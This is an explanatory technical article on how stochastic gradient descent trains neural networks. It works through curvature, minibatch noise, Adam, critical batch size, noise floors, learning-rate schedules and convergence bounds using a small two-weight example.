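# Stochastic gradient descent for training neural networks: how it works, why it finds only local approximate solutions, and what makes a solution good

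## Training a network as a search for low loss

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition, speech recognition and text generation. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training means finding values for them that make the network's outputs agree with a set of examples. SGD usually starts from random weights. At each step it draws a few examples at random, computes which small change to the weights would reduce the error on those examples fastest, and makes that change. Cauchy published the parent method, gradient descent, in 1847, and Robbins and Monro proposed the stochastic version in 1951. SGD and descendants of it such as Adam and AdamW remain the most popular algorithms in deep learning, according to Schmidt (2026), in *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to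 machine learning practice in 2026?*

A network is a function h(x; w) that takes an input x and a list of weights w and returns a prediction. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of telling dogs from cats. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers (red, green and blue for each pixel), which the network has to turn into 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. It does this in layers, each of which typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a further weight to each result, applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly max(0, z), and passes the output to the next layer. Training changes w and usually leaves the number and shape of the layers fixed. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest had about 60 million weights.

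### Training loss and expected loss

A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong a prediction is. Half the squared error, ½(h(x; w) − y)², is a common choice, where y is the right answer. The training loss is the average of this number over the n training examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The expected loss is the average over every pair (x, y) that the source of the data could produce, with each pair weighted by its probability under the source's distribution P:

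R(w) = E[ℓ(h(x; w), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

We can compute L from the training examples, but we can't compute R for a real task, because we would need to know the probability of every possible photograph together with its correct label. R is still the quantity that matters, since people build networks to use on inputs that nobody has labelled yet. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) therefore treats minimizing L as the practical problem and R as the true measure of interest. It gives the extreme example of a function that stores all the training examples and answers arbitrarily on everything else, which makes no errors in training but is useless on new inputs.

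The difference R(w) − L(w) is the generalization gap. To estimate it, researchers hold back some examples as test data and measure the loss on them. This works well provided nobody uses the test data to choose the weights. For a fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the error rate on n test examples lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true error rate. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 1.4 percentage points. The guarantee does not apply to the training examples, because the weights depend on them.

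### Slope, step and curvature

The gradient ∇L(w) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which L rises when that weight alone increases. Taken together the entries point in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent moves the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. Hanada compares the procedure to finding low ground in complete darkness by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and then stopping it. If η is small enough, one step lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over all the training examples, while SGD estimates it from a minibatch, a random subset of them.

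How small η has to be depends on curvature. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½λw², a parabola with curvature λ. Its slope is λw, so one step changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If η is below 1/λ, the weight approaches the minimum at zero from one side. If η is between 1/λ and 2/λ, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. If η is above 2/λ, each step ends farther away.

With many weights, the curvature differs by direction, as described by the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the training loss. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. The direction with the largest curvature sets the tightest limit on η, so gradient descent on a bowl-shaped quadratic loss is stable only for η below 2/sharpness. On a real network, this limit is only a local guide. Schmidt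 points out that for neural networks no single bound on the curvature holds across all weight settings, and that a step beyond the safe limit can turn out to help several steps later.

Gradient descent stops only at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. No setting of the weights has lower loss than a global minimum, while a local minimum may have higher loss than settings farther away but not than those nearby. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* gives the usual test, which uses the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A stationary point is a local minimum if they are all positive, a local maximum if they are all negative, and a saddle point if some are positive and some negative. With many weights, a mixture of signs is likely, so saddle points probably outnumber minima, according to the chapter.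 The test is inconclusive when some eigenvalues are zero and the others are positive.

The training loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and a network with two weights is enough to show this. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also global, whereas a nonconvex function can have local minima that are not.

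### A network with two weights

Let the network have one input, a first layer that multiplies by b, and a second layer that multiplies by a, with no nonlinear function between them. Its prediction is a·b·x. Let there be two training examples, (x = 1, y = 1.5) and (x = 1, y = 0.5). The same input comes with two different answers, as happens with noisy measurements, so no choice of weights can fit both. The training loss is the average of two half squared errors:

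L(a, b) = ½ · [½(ab − 1.5)² + ½(ab − 0.5)²] = ½(ab − 1)² + 1/8

The 1/8 comes from the disagreement between the examples, and no weights can remove it. The rest of the error is zero whenever ab = 1. The global minima therefore form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The points (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all lie on it.

The gradient has two entries:

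∂L/∂a = (ab − 1)b and ∂L/∂b = (ab − 1)a

Both derivatives are zero on the curve and at a = b = 0. We can classify these points using the Hessian, which has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 in the other two entries.

On the curve, where ab = 1, the off-diagonal entries equal 1 and the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. Its eigenvector points along the curve, where the loss does not change. The other eigenvalue equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so the sharpness is a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and just over 100 at (10, 0.1), and it has no upper limit. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves the general version for any loss that depends on two weights only through their product. At a minimum of such a loss, the sharpness is (a² + b²) times the second derivative of the loss with respect to the product.

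At the origin the loss is 5/8. The Hessian there has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and the origin is a saddle point. Moving from the origin toward (1, 1) lowers the loss, and moving toward (1, −1) raises it. The loss is not convex, because the origin lies halfway between two global minima, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and has a higher loss than the 1/8 at each of them.

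Suppose a step starts at a = 2, b = 0.25 with η = 0.1. The product is 0.5, the loss is ½(0.5)² + 0.125 = 0.25, and the gradient is (−0.5 × 0.25, −0.5 × 2) = (−0.125, −1). Subtracting η times the gradient gives a = 2.0125 and b = 0.35. The product is now about 0.704 and the loss about 0.169. Nearly all the movement was in b, because any change in b is multiplied by the large value of a.

Further steps carry the weights towards roughly (2.04, 0.49), where the sharpness is about 4.4. Starting at (1, 0.5) instead leads to a different minimum. The product of the two weights is again 0.5, so the initial predictions and loss are the same as before, but with the same learning rate the weights move towards roughly (1.20, 0.83), where the sharpness is about 2.1.

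This small model belongs to a family that theorists study. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) covers the version in which a, b and the target are matrices. The saddles are unstable there too, so gradient descent moves away from them after a slight push. The small model is limited because every point on ab = 1 computes the same function of x and therefore has the same expected loss, however sharp it is. If the source's answers at x = 1 averaged 1.2, all of these points would be equally wrong. In a larger network, two global minima can give the same outputs on all the training examples but different outputs on other inputs.

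### A solver without a certificate

In optimization, a solver is a program that takes a stated problem and returns values for its variables. SGD is a local, approximate solver. It is local because each step uses only the slope at the current point, and approximate because it stops before it reaches an exact minimum. In the example above, six steps from (2, 0.25) bring the loss within 0.0002 of 1/8. Each further step removes a little under half of the remaining error in the product, so the error shrinks but never reaches exactly zero.

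Unlike stochastic gradient descent, a linear programming solver, which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, can prove that its solution is globally optimal. Suppose a farm needs at least 4 tonnes of feed containing at least 6 units of protein. Barley costs 2 a tonne and contains 1 unit of protein per tonne; beans cost 3 and contain 2. With x tonnes of barley and y of beans, the constraints are x + y ≥ 4 and x + 2y ≥ 6, and the cost is 2x + 3y. Buying 2 tonnes of each meets both constraints and costs 10. Adding the two constraints gives 2x + 3y ≥ 10, so no plan can cost less. This inequality is a certificate of global optimality, which anyone can check without searching through the alternatives.

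Solvers find such combinations of constraints automatically by working on a companion problem, the dual. Each feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the cost, and the difference between this bound and the current plan's cost (the duality gap) limits how much better any other plan could be. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, tested their solver on eleven very large linear programs, with between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzero coefficients. It solved eight of them to a gap of 1% within six days on one machine. Like a trained network, these answers are approximate and were found using gradients, but they come with a known limit on how far they are from the best possible cost. That limit is reliable only if the answer satisfies the constraints closely. On a problem from the Irish electricity grid, another solver with loose default settings returned a cost more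 than 13% away from the true optimum.

There is usually no such figure for network training. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, uses training as an example of local optimization, which it says gives "no information about how suboptimal the point found is". Some methods do find the global solution of a general nonconvex problem, but the computation they need in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which rules them out for millions of weights. The usual losses cannot go below zero, so the training loss itself gives a crude bound, and a network with a loss of 0.001 is within 0.001 of the global minimum. This bound is of little use when the loss levels off well above zero, as it must in the two-weight network, and for a large network nobody knows how to do the algebra that gave the 1/8.

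Losses near zero are common in overparameterized networks, which have more weights than they need to fit the training data exactly. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) defines these as networks with more weights than the number of training examples times the number of outputs. Their global minima typically form a continuous set, as in a two-weight example where the minima form the curve ab = 1, so knowing that a method has reached a global minimum doesn't tell us which one. The lowest training loss is not a safe guide to a good solution either, because an optimizer that gets closer to the exact optimum can end up with no better test loss (*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, 2026).

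*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) groups these problems under "optimization and selection". They come down to two questions: how low a training loss a search can reach when it follows only the local slope and stops early, and which reachable point it should end at to get low loss on inputs outside the training set.

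## Estimating the gradient from a random subset of the data

The steps in the two-weight example used both of its training examples. A real task may have millions or billions, and using them all for every step is very slow, so SGD estimates the gradient from a few of them.

### From dose experiments to neural networks

The idea began as a way of running experiments. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, imagined an experimenter who can set a level x, such as a dose, and observe a response that varies at random. The average response M(x) rises with x along an unknown curve. The experimenter wants the level θ at which the average response equals a chosen value α, and after the k-th experiment moves to

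x_(k+1) = x_k + a_k(α − y_k)

where y_k is the observed response and a_k is a positive step that shrinks roughly as 1/k. One of their applications was a test that shows only whether a subject responded (y = 1) or did not (y = 0). To find the dose at which half of all subjects respond, set α = ½. Each response then lowers the next dose by half of a_k, and each non-response raises it by the same amount. A single test reveals very little, yet Robbins and Monro proved that x_k converges to θ in probability if the responses are bounded and the curve never falls and has a positive slope at θ. They added that an experimenter may prefer to make r tests at the same level and use their mean, and that the proof still holds. That is already a minibatch.

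The scheme becomes SGD when M is the slope of a loss and α = 0. The rule is then x_(k+1) = x_k − a_k·y_k, where y_k is a noisy measurement of the slope. For a neural network, y_k is the gradient on a randomly chosen example. Frank Rosenblatt trained the perceptron, an early one-layer network, this way in the 1950s. Networks with many layers also needed backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input to compute the derivative for every weight in one sweep. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published it in 1986.

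### The algorithm

One run of SGD with minibatches of size B on n training examples goes as follows:

1. Put the examples in random order.
2. Take the next B examples as the minibatch.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on each of them at the current weights, and average the B gradients.
4. Subtract η times this average from the weights.
5. Go back to step 2 until the examples run out. This completes one epoch. Then shuffle again and start the next epoch.

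With a million examples and B = 250, an epoch contains 4,000 steps, while full-batch gradient descent would take one step for the same amount of computation.

In the two-weight network, a minibatch can be a single example. At a = 2 and b = 0.25 the prediction is 0.5. The example with answer 1.5 has the gradient (−0.25, −2), and the example with answer 0.5 has the gradient (0, 0), because the prediction is already correct. The full-batch gradient, (−0.125, −1), is the average of the two. With η = 0.1, a step on one example either moves the weights twice as far as the full-batch step or leaves them unchanged, depending on which example is drawn.

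### Right on average, with a known error

Write g_i for the gradient on example i at the current weights, G for the full-batch gradient and ĝ for the minibatch average. A random draw is equally likely to pick any example, so

E[g] = Σᵢ (1/n) g_i = G

E[ĝ] = (1/B)(G + G + … + G) = G

So the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. This holds whether or not a minibatch can contain the same example twice, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the draws depend on each other.

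During the first epoch, the examples in the next minibatch have not yet influenced the weights, so their average gradient is also an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. Bottou and colleagues point out that, while the number of steps is small compared with n, SGD on the training loss and SGD on the expected loss behave almost identically. From the second epoch on, the weights depend on every example, so this equivalence no longer holds.

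The size of the error depends on how much the examples disagree. For a single weight, let σ² be the variance of the per-example gradients, the average of (g_i − G)². If the B draws are independent, their variances add, and dividing the sum by B gives

Var(ĝ) = Bσ²/B² = σ²/B

The shuffled algorithm draws without replacement, so an example with an unusually large gradient cannot come up again in the same minibatch, and those left to draw are slightly below average. The errors partly cancel, and the variance is smaller:

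Var(ĝ) = (σ²/B) · (n − B)/(n − 1)

The correction factor is 1 for a minibatch of one example and 0 when the minibatch is the whole training set.

Take four examples whose gradients for some weight are 4, 2, −1 and 3. Their mean is 2. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 0, 9 and 1, so the variance is 14/4 = 3.5. There are six possible minibatches of two different examples:

| Minibatch | Average gradient | Squared distance from 2 |
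|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4, −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 4, 3 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 2, −1 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| −1, 3 | 1 | 1 |

The six averages have a mean of 2, as the proof requires, and a variance of 7/6. The formula gives the same variance, (3.5/2) × (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 7/6. If the same example could be drawn twice, the variance would be 1.75. Every pair's average has the right sign, although a step on the third example alone would move the weight in the wrong direction.

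For a large training set, the correction hardly matters. With n = 1,000,000 and B = 250, it is 0.99975. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the size of the minibatch and barely on the size of the training set. A minibatch of 250 is about as good for a billion examples as for a million, if the examples vary as much.

### What a larger minibatch buys

The typical error of the estimate is the square root of its variance, σ/√B. Using four times as many examples takes four times as much computation but only halves the error. With σ² = 3.5 and independent draws, the typical error is 1.87 for one example, 0.94 for four and 0.47 for sixteen. The same computation could instead cover several separate steps, each starting from better weights than the last.

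Bottou and colleagues argue against full batches using the example of a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Full-batch gradient descent needs ten times as much computation as it would on the smaller set to take exactly the same step, while SGD is unaffected by the extra copies. Real training sets rarely contain exact copies, but they contain many near-copies.

They also compared the two approaches on a collection of news stories, using a convex loss. For the same number of gradient computations over ten epochs, SGD reduced the training loss much faster than a full-batch method that also estimates curvature. But SGD's progress slowed sharply after one or two epochs, and finding a good step size took several trial runs. Bottou and colleagues expect the full-batch method to overtake SGD if the run is long enough.

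Theory for strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some positive number, leads to the same conclusion. To come within ε of the minimum, full-batch gradient descent needs computation proportional to n·log(1/ε), while SGD needs computation proportional to 1/ε, whatever the value of n. For n = 100 million and ε = 0.001, these expressions are about 690 million and 1,000. Both omit unknown constant factors, so their ratio is only a rough indication, but it shows why SGD needs less computation when data are plentiful and moderate accuracy is enough.

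### Momentum and Adam

A larger minibatch is not the only way to average out noise. An optimizer can also average over earlier minibatches, whose gradients it has already computed. Momentum does this with a running average m, which starts at zero:

m ← βm + (1 − β)ĝ

w ← w − ηm

With the common setting β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the average, the one before it 0.09, the next 0.081, and so on. If the gradients were independent draws at fixed network weights, the variance of m would settle at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single minibatch gradient, or one nineteenth. In practice the network's weights move, so the older gradients are out of date. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) proved for a broad class of nonconvex losses that momentum permits minibatches smaller by this same factor but requires proportionally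 more steps, so it does not reduce the total work.

Because m starts at zero, it is too small at first. If the gradients 4, 2, −1 and 3 arrive in that order, m is 0.4, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.66, well below their mean of 2. Dividing by 1 − βᵗ after step t removes this bias and gives 4, 2.95, 1.49 and 1.93.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, uses this correction and adds a second running average, of the squared gradients:

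m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)ĝ

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ²

w ← w − η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ and v̂ are the bias-corrected averages, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and every operation applies to each weight separately. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Since both m̂ and √v̂ scale with the gradient, multiplying all the gradients of one weight by 100 leaves its steps almost unchanged.

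On the first step m̂ = ĝ and v̂ = ĝ², so each weight moves by almost exactly η, opposite in sign to its gradient. From a = 2 and b = 0.25 with η = 0.1, a full-batch Adam step leads to (2.1, 0.35), while gradient descent went to (2.0125, 0.35). Because of the division, Adam's minibatch steps are also no longer right on average. With the four gradients above and one example per minibatch, the first step is −η for three of the examples and +η for the outlier, whether the outlier's gradient is −1 or −100.

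### The critical batch size

Processors can work on different examples of a minibatch at the same time, but each step has to wait for the one before it. A larger minibatch therefore shortens training if it reduces the number of steps, even though each step uses more computation. How large the minibatch can get before this stops helping depends on the noise in the gradient estimate.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out the limit by asking how much one step can lower the loss. For one weight with slope G and curvature λ, a step with learning rate η changes the loss on average by

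−ηG² + ½η²λ(G² + σ²/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, and noise makes it larger. With the best choice of η, the loss falls by

(G²/2λ) / (1 + (σ²/G²)/B)

The ratio σ²/G² is the gradient noise scale. Doubling B nearly doubles the progress per step when B is far below this scale, and adds almost nothing when B is far above it. At B = σ²/G², a step makes half of the greatest possible progress. For the gradients 4, 2, −1 and 3, the noise scale is 3.5/4 = 0.875, so with independent draws a batch of one example makes 53% of the greatest possible progress, a batch of two makes 70% and a batch of eight makes 90%.

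For a network with many weights, McCandlish and colleagues calculate the noise scale by adding up the variances of all the gradient's entries and dividing by the gradient's squared length. In the two-weight network, the summed variance is (a² + b²)/4 and the squared length is (ab − 1)²(a² + b²), so the noise scale is 1/(4(ab − 1)²). It is 1 at the starting point (2, 0.25), about 2.9 after one full-batch step, and 2,500 when ab reaches 0.99. It grows because the gradient shrinks toward zero as ab approaches 1, while the variance does not.

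For whole training runs, McCandlish and colleagues found that the number of steps S and the number of examples processed E needed to reach a given loss fit the curve

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min is the fewest steps possible with very large minibatches and E_min the fewest examples possible with very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. A run at this size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples. Across their tasks it ranged from about 20 images, for a small network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations for a system that plays the video game Dota 2. The noise scale, measured cheaply during a run, was usually within about a factor of ten of the critical size, and both typically grew at least tenfold during training. McCandlish and colleagues were frank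 that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", among them that the curvature is the same in every direction.

### Measuring it in language models

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) doubted that the noise scale would work for language models, which people train with Adam and whose loss curves much more in some directions than in others. They measured the critical size directly on OLMo, a family of language models whose weights and training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. They started several branches from a saved point in a training run. Each branch multiplied the minibatch size by a factor k and the learning rate by √k, the usual rule for Adam (for SGD, the rule is to multiply the learning rate by k). After 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), they took as the critical size the largest minibatch whose loss was within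 0.01 of the loss with every smaller one.

For the models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the critical size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or nearly 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model did not follow the same trend. McCandlish and colleagues had tested only one kind of language model, a small recurrent network, so the agreement they found between the noise scale and the critical size may not hold for today's much larger models.

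The growth suggests starting with small minibatches and enlarging them later. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-weight model on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 documents per step and doubling that number after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They then lowered the learning rate to zero over 50 billion tokens. This run took 43% fewer steps than one with 1,024 documents throughout, and its final training loss was 2.543, compared with 2.549 for the other run. A run with 4,096 documents from the start took 75% fewer steps and ended at 2.551. These differences in loss are smaller than the 0.01 tolerance used in the measurement, and the run with 1,024 documents throughout did slightly better on a set of question-answering tasks. The experiment is good evidence that the larger minibatches did little harm, but only weak evidence that they improved the trained model.

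In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) studied what determines the critical minibatch size for a whole training run. They defined it as the largest minibatch that needs at most 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling, where doubling the minibatch halves the number of steps. Their models had between 85 million and 1.2 billion weights. When they increased the weights and the training tokens together, the critical size grew as the number of weights to the power 0.47. When they increased only the weights, the exponent dropped to 0.087, so a model 14 times larger had a critical size only about a quarter larger. When they increased only the tokens, the critical size grew about as much as when they increased both, so the amount of data accounts for nearly all of the growth.

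This is consistent with the noise scale rising as the loss falls, since a longer run spends more of its time at low loss. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies Zhang and colleagues' law in the form 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. This formula gives a critical batch size of about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. Merrill and colleagues could not establish that the growth they saw within a run would produce such a law.

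Fazla and colleagues give another reason to enlarge minibatches during training. They moved the weights of untrained OLMo2 models, a later generation of OLMo, in random directions from their initial values, and found that the variance of the gradient grew as the distance moved raised to a power between about 1 and 1.5. In the two-weight network the power is 2, if we measure distance from the origin. Training does not move weights in random directions, so the measurement supports their explanation only indirectly. Still, a schedule that enlarged the minibatch according to distance beat fixed sizes at all three model sizes they tried. Their 1-billion-weight model reached a validation loss (the loss on held-out text) of 2.633 in 8,015 steps, against 2.685 in 152,588 steps with small minibatches and 2.670 in 4,769 steps with large ones. Training took only about 20% less time than with small minibatches,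 because the processors still had to process the same number of tokens.

The trade-off curve that defines the critical size may depend on how the learning rate changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of up to 1 billion weights at a constant learning rate, which many recent language models use for most of their training. Smaller minibatches needed less data to reach a fairly high loss, as McCandlish and colleagues' curve implies, but more data to reach a lower one. The formula for the change in loss explains this reversal. With a small fixed η, a step lowers the loss on average only if B is greater than about ½ηλσ²/G², and this threshold rises as the slope G shrinks. A minibatch that was large enough early in the run eventually falls below it, and processing more examples then stops lowering the loss unless the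 learning rate is reduced.

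## Why the solution is only approximate

With a fixed learning rate and a fixed minibatch size, SGD usually stops making progress before it reaches a minimum, because gradient noise keeps pushing the weights away from it. For a loss with a single weight, we can calculate exactly how far the weight stays from the minimum.

### The noise floor

Take the parabola ½hw², where h is the curvature. SGD replaces its slope hw with hw + ξ, where ξ is gradient noise with mean zero and variance σ². One step gives

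w ← w − η(hw + ξ) = (1 − ηh)w − ηξ

At the minimum the slope is zero, but the step is −ηξ, so the weight moves off again. To find the average effect, square both sides and take expectations. The product of w and ξ averages to zero, which leaves

E[w²] ← (1 − ηh)²E[w²] + η²σ²

The first term shrinks the spread of the weight, and the second adds the same amount at every step. They balance when E[w²] = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). The loss at the minimum is zero, so the average excess loss is ½h times this:

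average excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh))

This level is called the noise floor. With h = 1, σ² = 4 and η = 0.1, it is 0.105, and the weight is typically about 0.46 from the minimum. Halving η to 0.05 lowers the floor to 0.051. Keeping η = 0.1 and using minibatches of four divides σ² by four and lowers the floor to 0.026.

A lower floor takes longer to reach. Starting from w = 10, the average loss falls to twice the floor after 30 steps at η = 0.1 and after 68 steps at η = 0.05. Cutting η to 0.025 gives nearly the same floor as using a minibatch of four. The smaller η takes 150 steps of one gradient each, and the minibatch takes 36 steps of four, or 144 gradients in total. Since the computation is almost equal, the larger minibatch is better only if the four gradients can run in parallel.

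The two-weight network has a noise floor too. At the minimum (1, 1), the examples with answers 1.5 and 0.5 have gradients (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). These cancel in a full batch, but SGD on single examples keeps moving the weights. The curvature across the valley is 2 and the noise variance is 0.5, so at η = 0.1 the loss averages about 0.014 above its minimum of 1/8.

SGD has no noise floor at an interpolating solution, where the weights fit every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is zero there. Schmidt notes that SGD with a constant learning rate can then converge almost as fast as full-batch gradient descent, and that some image-recognition networks come close to fitting every example exactly. Language models do not, because a partial sentence usually has more than one acceptable next word.

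### Lowering the learning rate

A high learning rate gives fast progress far from the minimum, where the slope outweighs the noise, but it has to be lowered near the minimum, where the noise outweighs the slope. Schmidt calls these two phases of a run gradient-dominated and noise-dominated.

Learning-rate decay means starting with a high η and lowering it later. The floor for η = 0.01 is 0.010. Starting from w = 10, getting within twice that floor takes 424 steps if η is 0.01 throughout. With 30 steps at η = 0.1 before switching to 0.01, it takes 175 in total.

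To remove the floor altogether, η has to go to zero, but not too quickly. The classical conditions, which go back to Robbins and Monro, are

Σ η_k = ∞ and Σ η_k² < ∞

If the first sum is finite, the weight can stop short of the minimum. With h = 1 and learning rates 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which sum to 0.2, a weight that starts at 10 never gets below about 8.1 on average. The second condition limits the total noise that the steps add. The sequence 1/k satisfies both conditions. The second condition is not always necessary, though. The sequence 1/√k violates it, but the average excess loss on the one-weight loss still goes to zero because the floor falls along with η.

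The step-size sequence 1/k is ideal if the curvature h is 1. After k steps the weight then equals minus the average of the k noise terms, so the average excess loss is σ²/(2k). But if h is 0.1, the weight is still nearly a quarter of its initial distance from the minimum after a million steps. Schmidt reports that this schedule works terribly in practice, except for some simple two-class classifiers.

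People who train networks use other schedules. A common one for ImageNet is to train for 60 epochs and cut the learning rate after epochs 20 and 40. Cosine annealing lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, η_k = ½η(1 + cos(πk/T)), and requires choosing the total number of steps T in advance. A newer strategy, warmup-stable-decay, raises the learning rate from a small value and then holds it constant. From time to time the trainer saves a checkpoint and lowers the learning rate from there to see how good the model becomes. If it is not good enough, training resumes from the checkpoint at the high rate. Schmidt favours this approach because nobody knows in advance when the noise will begin to dominate.

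### Averaging the weights

With a constant learning rate, the weight keeps jumping around on both sides of the minimum, so the average of its positions is much closer to the minimum than a typical position is. Polyak and Ruppert developed this averaging method around 1990. The running average does not affect the SGD steps and is used only at the end of training.

For the one-weight loss, averaging the positions over N steps gives an excess loss of about σ²/(2hN), which doesn't depend on the learning rate. With h = 1, σ² = 4 and η = 0.1, the floor without averaging is 0.105, while averaging 100 positions gives an excess loss of 0.018 and averaging 1,000 gives 0.002. Averaging matches the 1/k schedule for h = 1 and, unlike that schedule, doesn't require knowing h. Schmidt adds that near a minimum no method can handle the noise better in the long run, even one that uses second derivatives.

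Positions from early in the run make the average worse, so practical versions leave them out or give them little weight. One recent version, ScheduleFree, builds the average into the training steps and doesn't need a learning rate decay schedule. It was the only method to beat the AdamW baseline in the self-tuning track of the 2024 AlgoPerf competition for training algorithms, though its base learning rate still has to be tuned.

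When the loss is not convex, the average of two points can have a higher loss than either point. The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both global minima of the two-weight network. Their average is (1.25, 1.25), where the product of the weights is 1.5625 and the loss is 0.158 above the minimum. Averaging is safe only for points that are close together or lie in the same convex region.

### What theory guarantees for nonconvex losses

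For nonconvex losses, theorists usually aim only for a point where the gradient is small, because the computation needed to reach near-minimal loss can grow exponentially with the number of weights, as *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) notes. Even checking whether a point is a local minimum can be intractable.

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved the basic result for SGD. They assumed that the loss has a lower bound and that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved, so the curvature is never larger than M. The gradient estimate must be right on average, with a total variance over all weights of at most σ². With η no larger than 1/M, one step lowers the loss on average by at least

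½η‖∇L‖² − ½Mη²σ²

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the full-batch gradient. Add this up over N steps. The loss cannot fall by more than Δ, the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value, so the average of ‖∇L‖² over the N steps is at most

2Δ/(ηN) + Mησ²

The first term shrinks as the step size η grows, and the second term grows. The best η makes them equal, and the bound becomes 2√(2ΔMσ²/N). To bring this down to ε², we need N = 8ΔMσ²/ε⁴ steps. (Ghadimi and Lan write 1/ε² because their ε limits the squared length.) With Δ = M = 1 and σ² = 4, reaching a gradient of length 0.1 takes 320,000 steps, and reaching one of length 0.01 takes 3.2 billion.

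The guarantee applies to a step picked at random from the run, not to the last step, which people normally keep. The step with the smallest gradient would be a better choice, but finding it would require computing the full-batch gradient at every step. Ghadimi and Lan also analysed a version that makes several runs and keeps the result with the smallest gradient, as estimated on fresh samples.

The gradient can also be small far from a minimum. In the two-weight network, the point (0.01, 0.01) lies next to a saddle point. The gradient there has a length of only 0.014, but the loss is 0.625, five times the minimum. At (2, 0.25) the gradient is about 70 times longer, but the loss is lower, at 0.25.

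Arjevani, Foster and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019) that no method can improve on 1/ε⁴ under the same assumptions. They constructed a loss on which each exact gradient reveals at most one new weight that matters, and a method has to find about ΔM/ε² of these weights before the gradient can be small. They then added noise that makes each new weight's entry in the gradient zero on most draws and large enough on a few to be right on average. Each draw has a chance of about ε²/σ² of revealing the new weight, so finding one weight takes about σ²/ε² draws and finding all of them takes about ΔMσ²/ε⁴.

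This is a worst case built to be difficult, and real networks may be easier. Under the stronger assumption that the gradient on the same example changes little between nearby points, the number of gradient evaluations needed drops to the order of 1/ε³. Variance reduction methods achieve this by evaluating the same examples at two points. According to Schmidt, they have generally not helped in deep learning, although one did well with large minibatches in a recent comparison.

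Without noise, gradient descent needs about ΔM/ε² steps, and each step computes n gradients, one for each training example. Ignoring constant factors, SGD therefore needs fewer gradients when n is greater than σ²/ε². If σ² = 4, n must be more than 40,000 for ε = 0.01 and more than 4 million for ε = 0.001.

*LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes the same kind of guarantee for Adam when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme gradients are common enough to make the variance infinite. AI agents searched for better bounds, and the proof checker Lean verified them. If only the moments up to order α are finite, with α between 1 and 2, Adam reaches a gradient of length ε after about ε^(−2−α/(α−1)) samples. This is 1/ε⁴ at α = 2, where the variance is finite, and 1/ε⁵ at α = 1.5.

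### Whether real runs reach a small gradient

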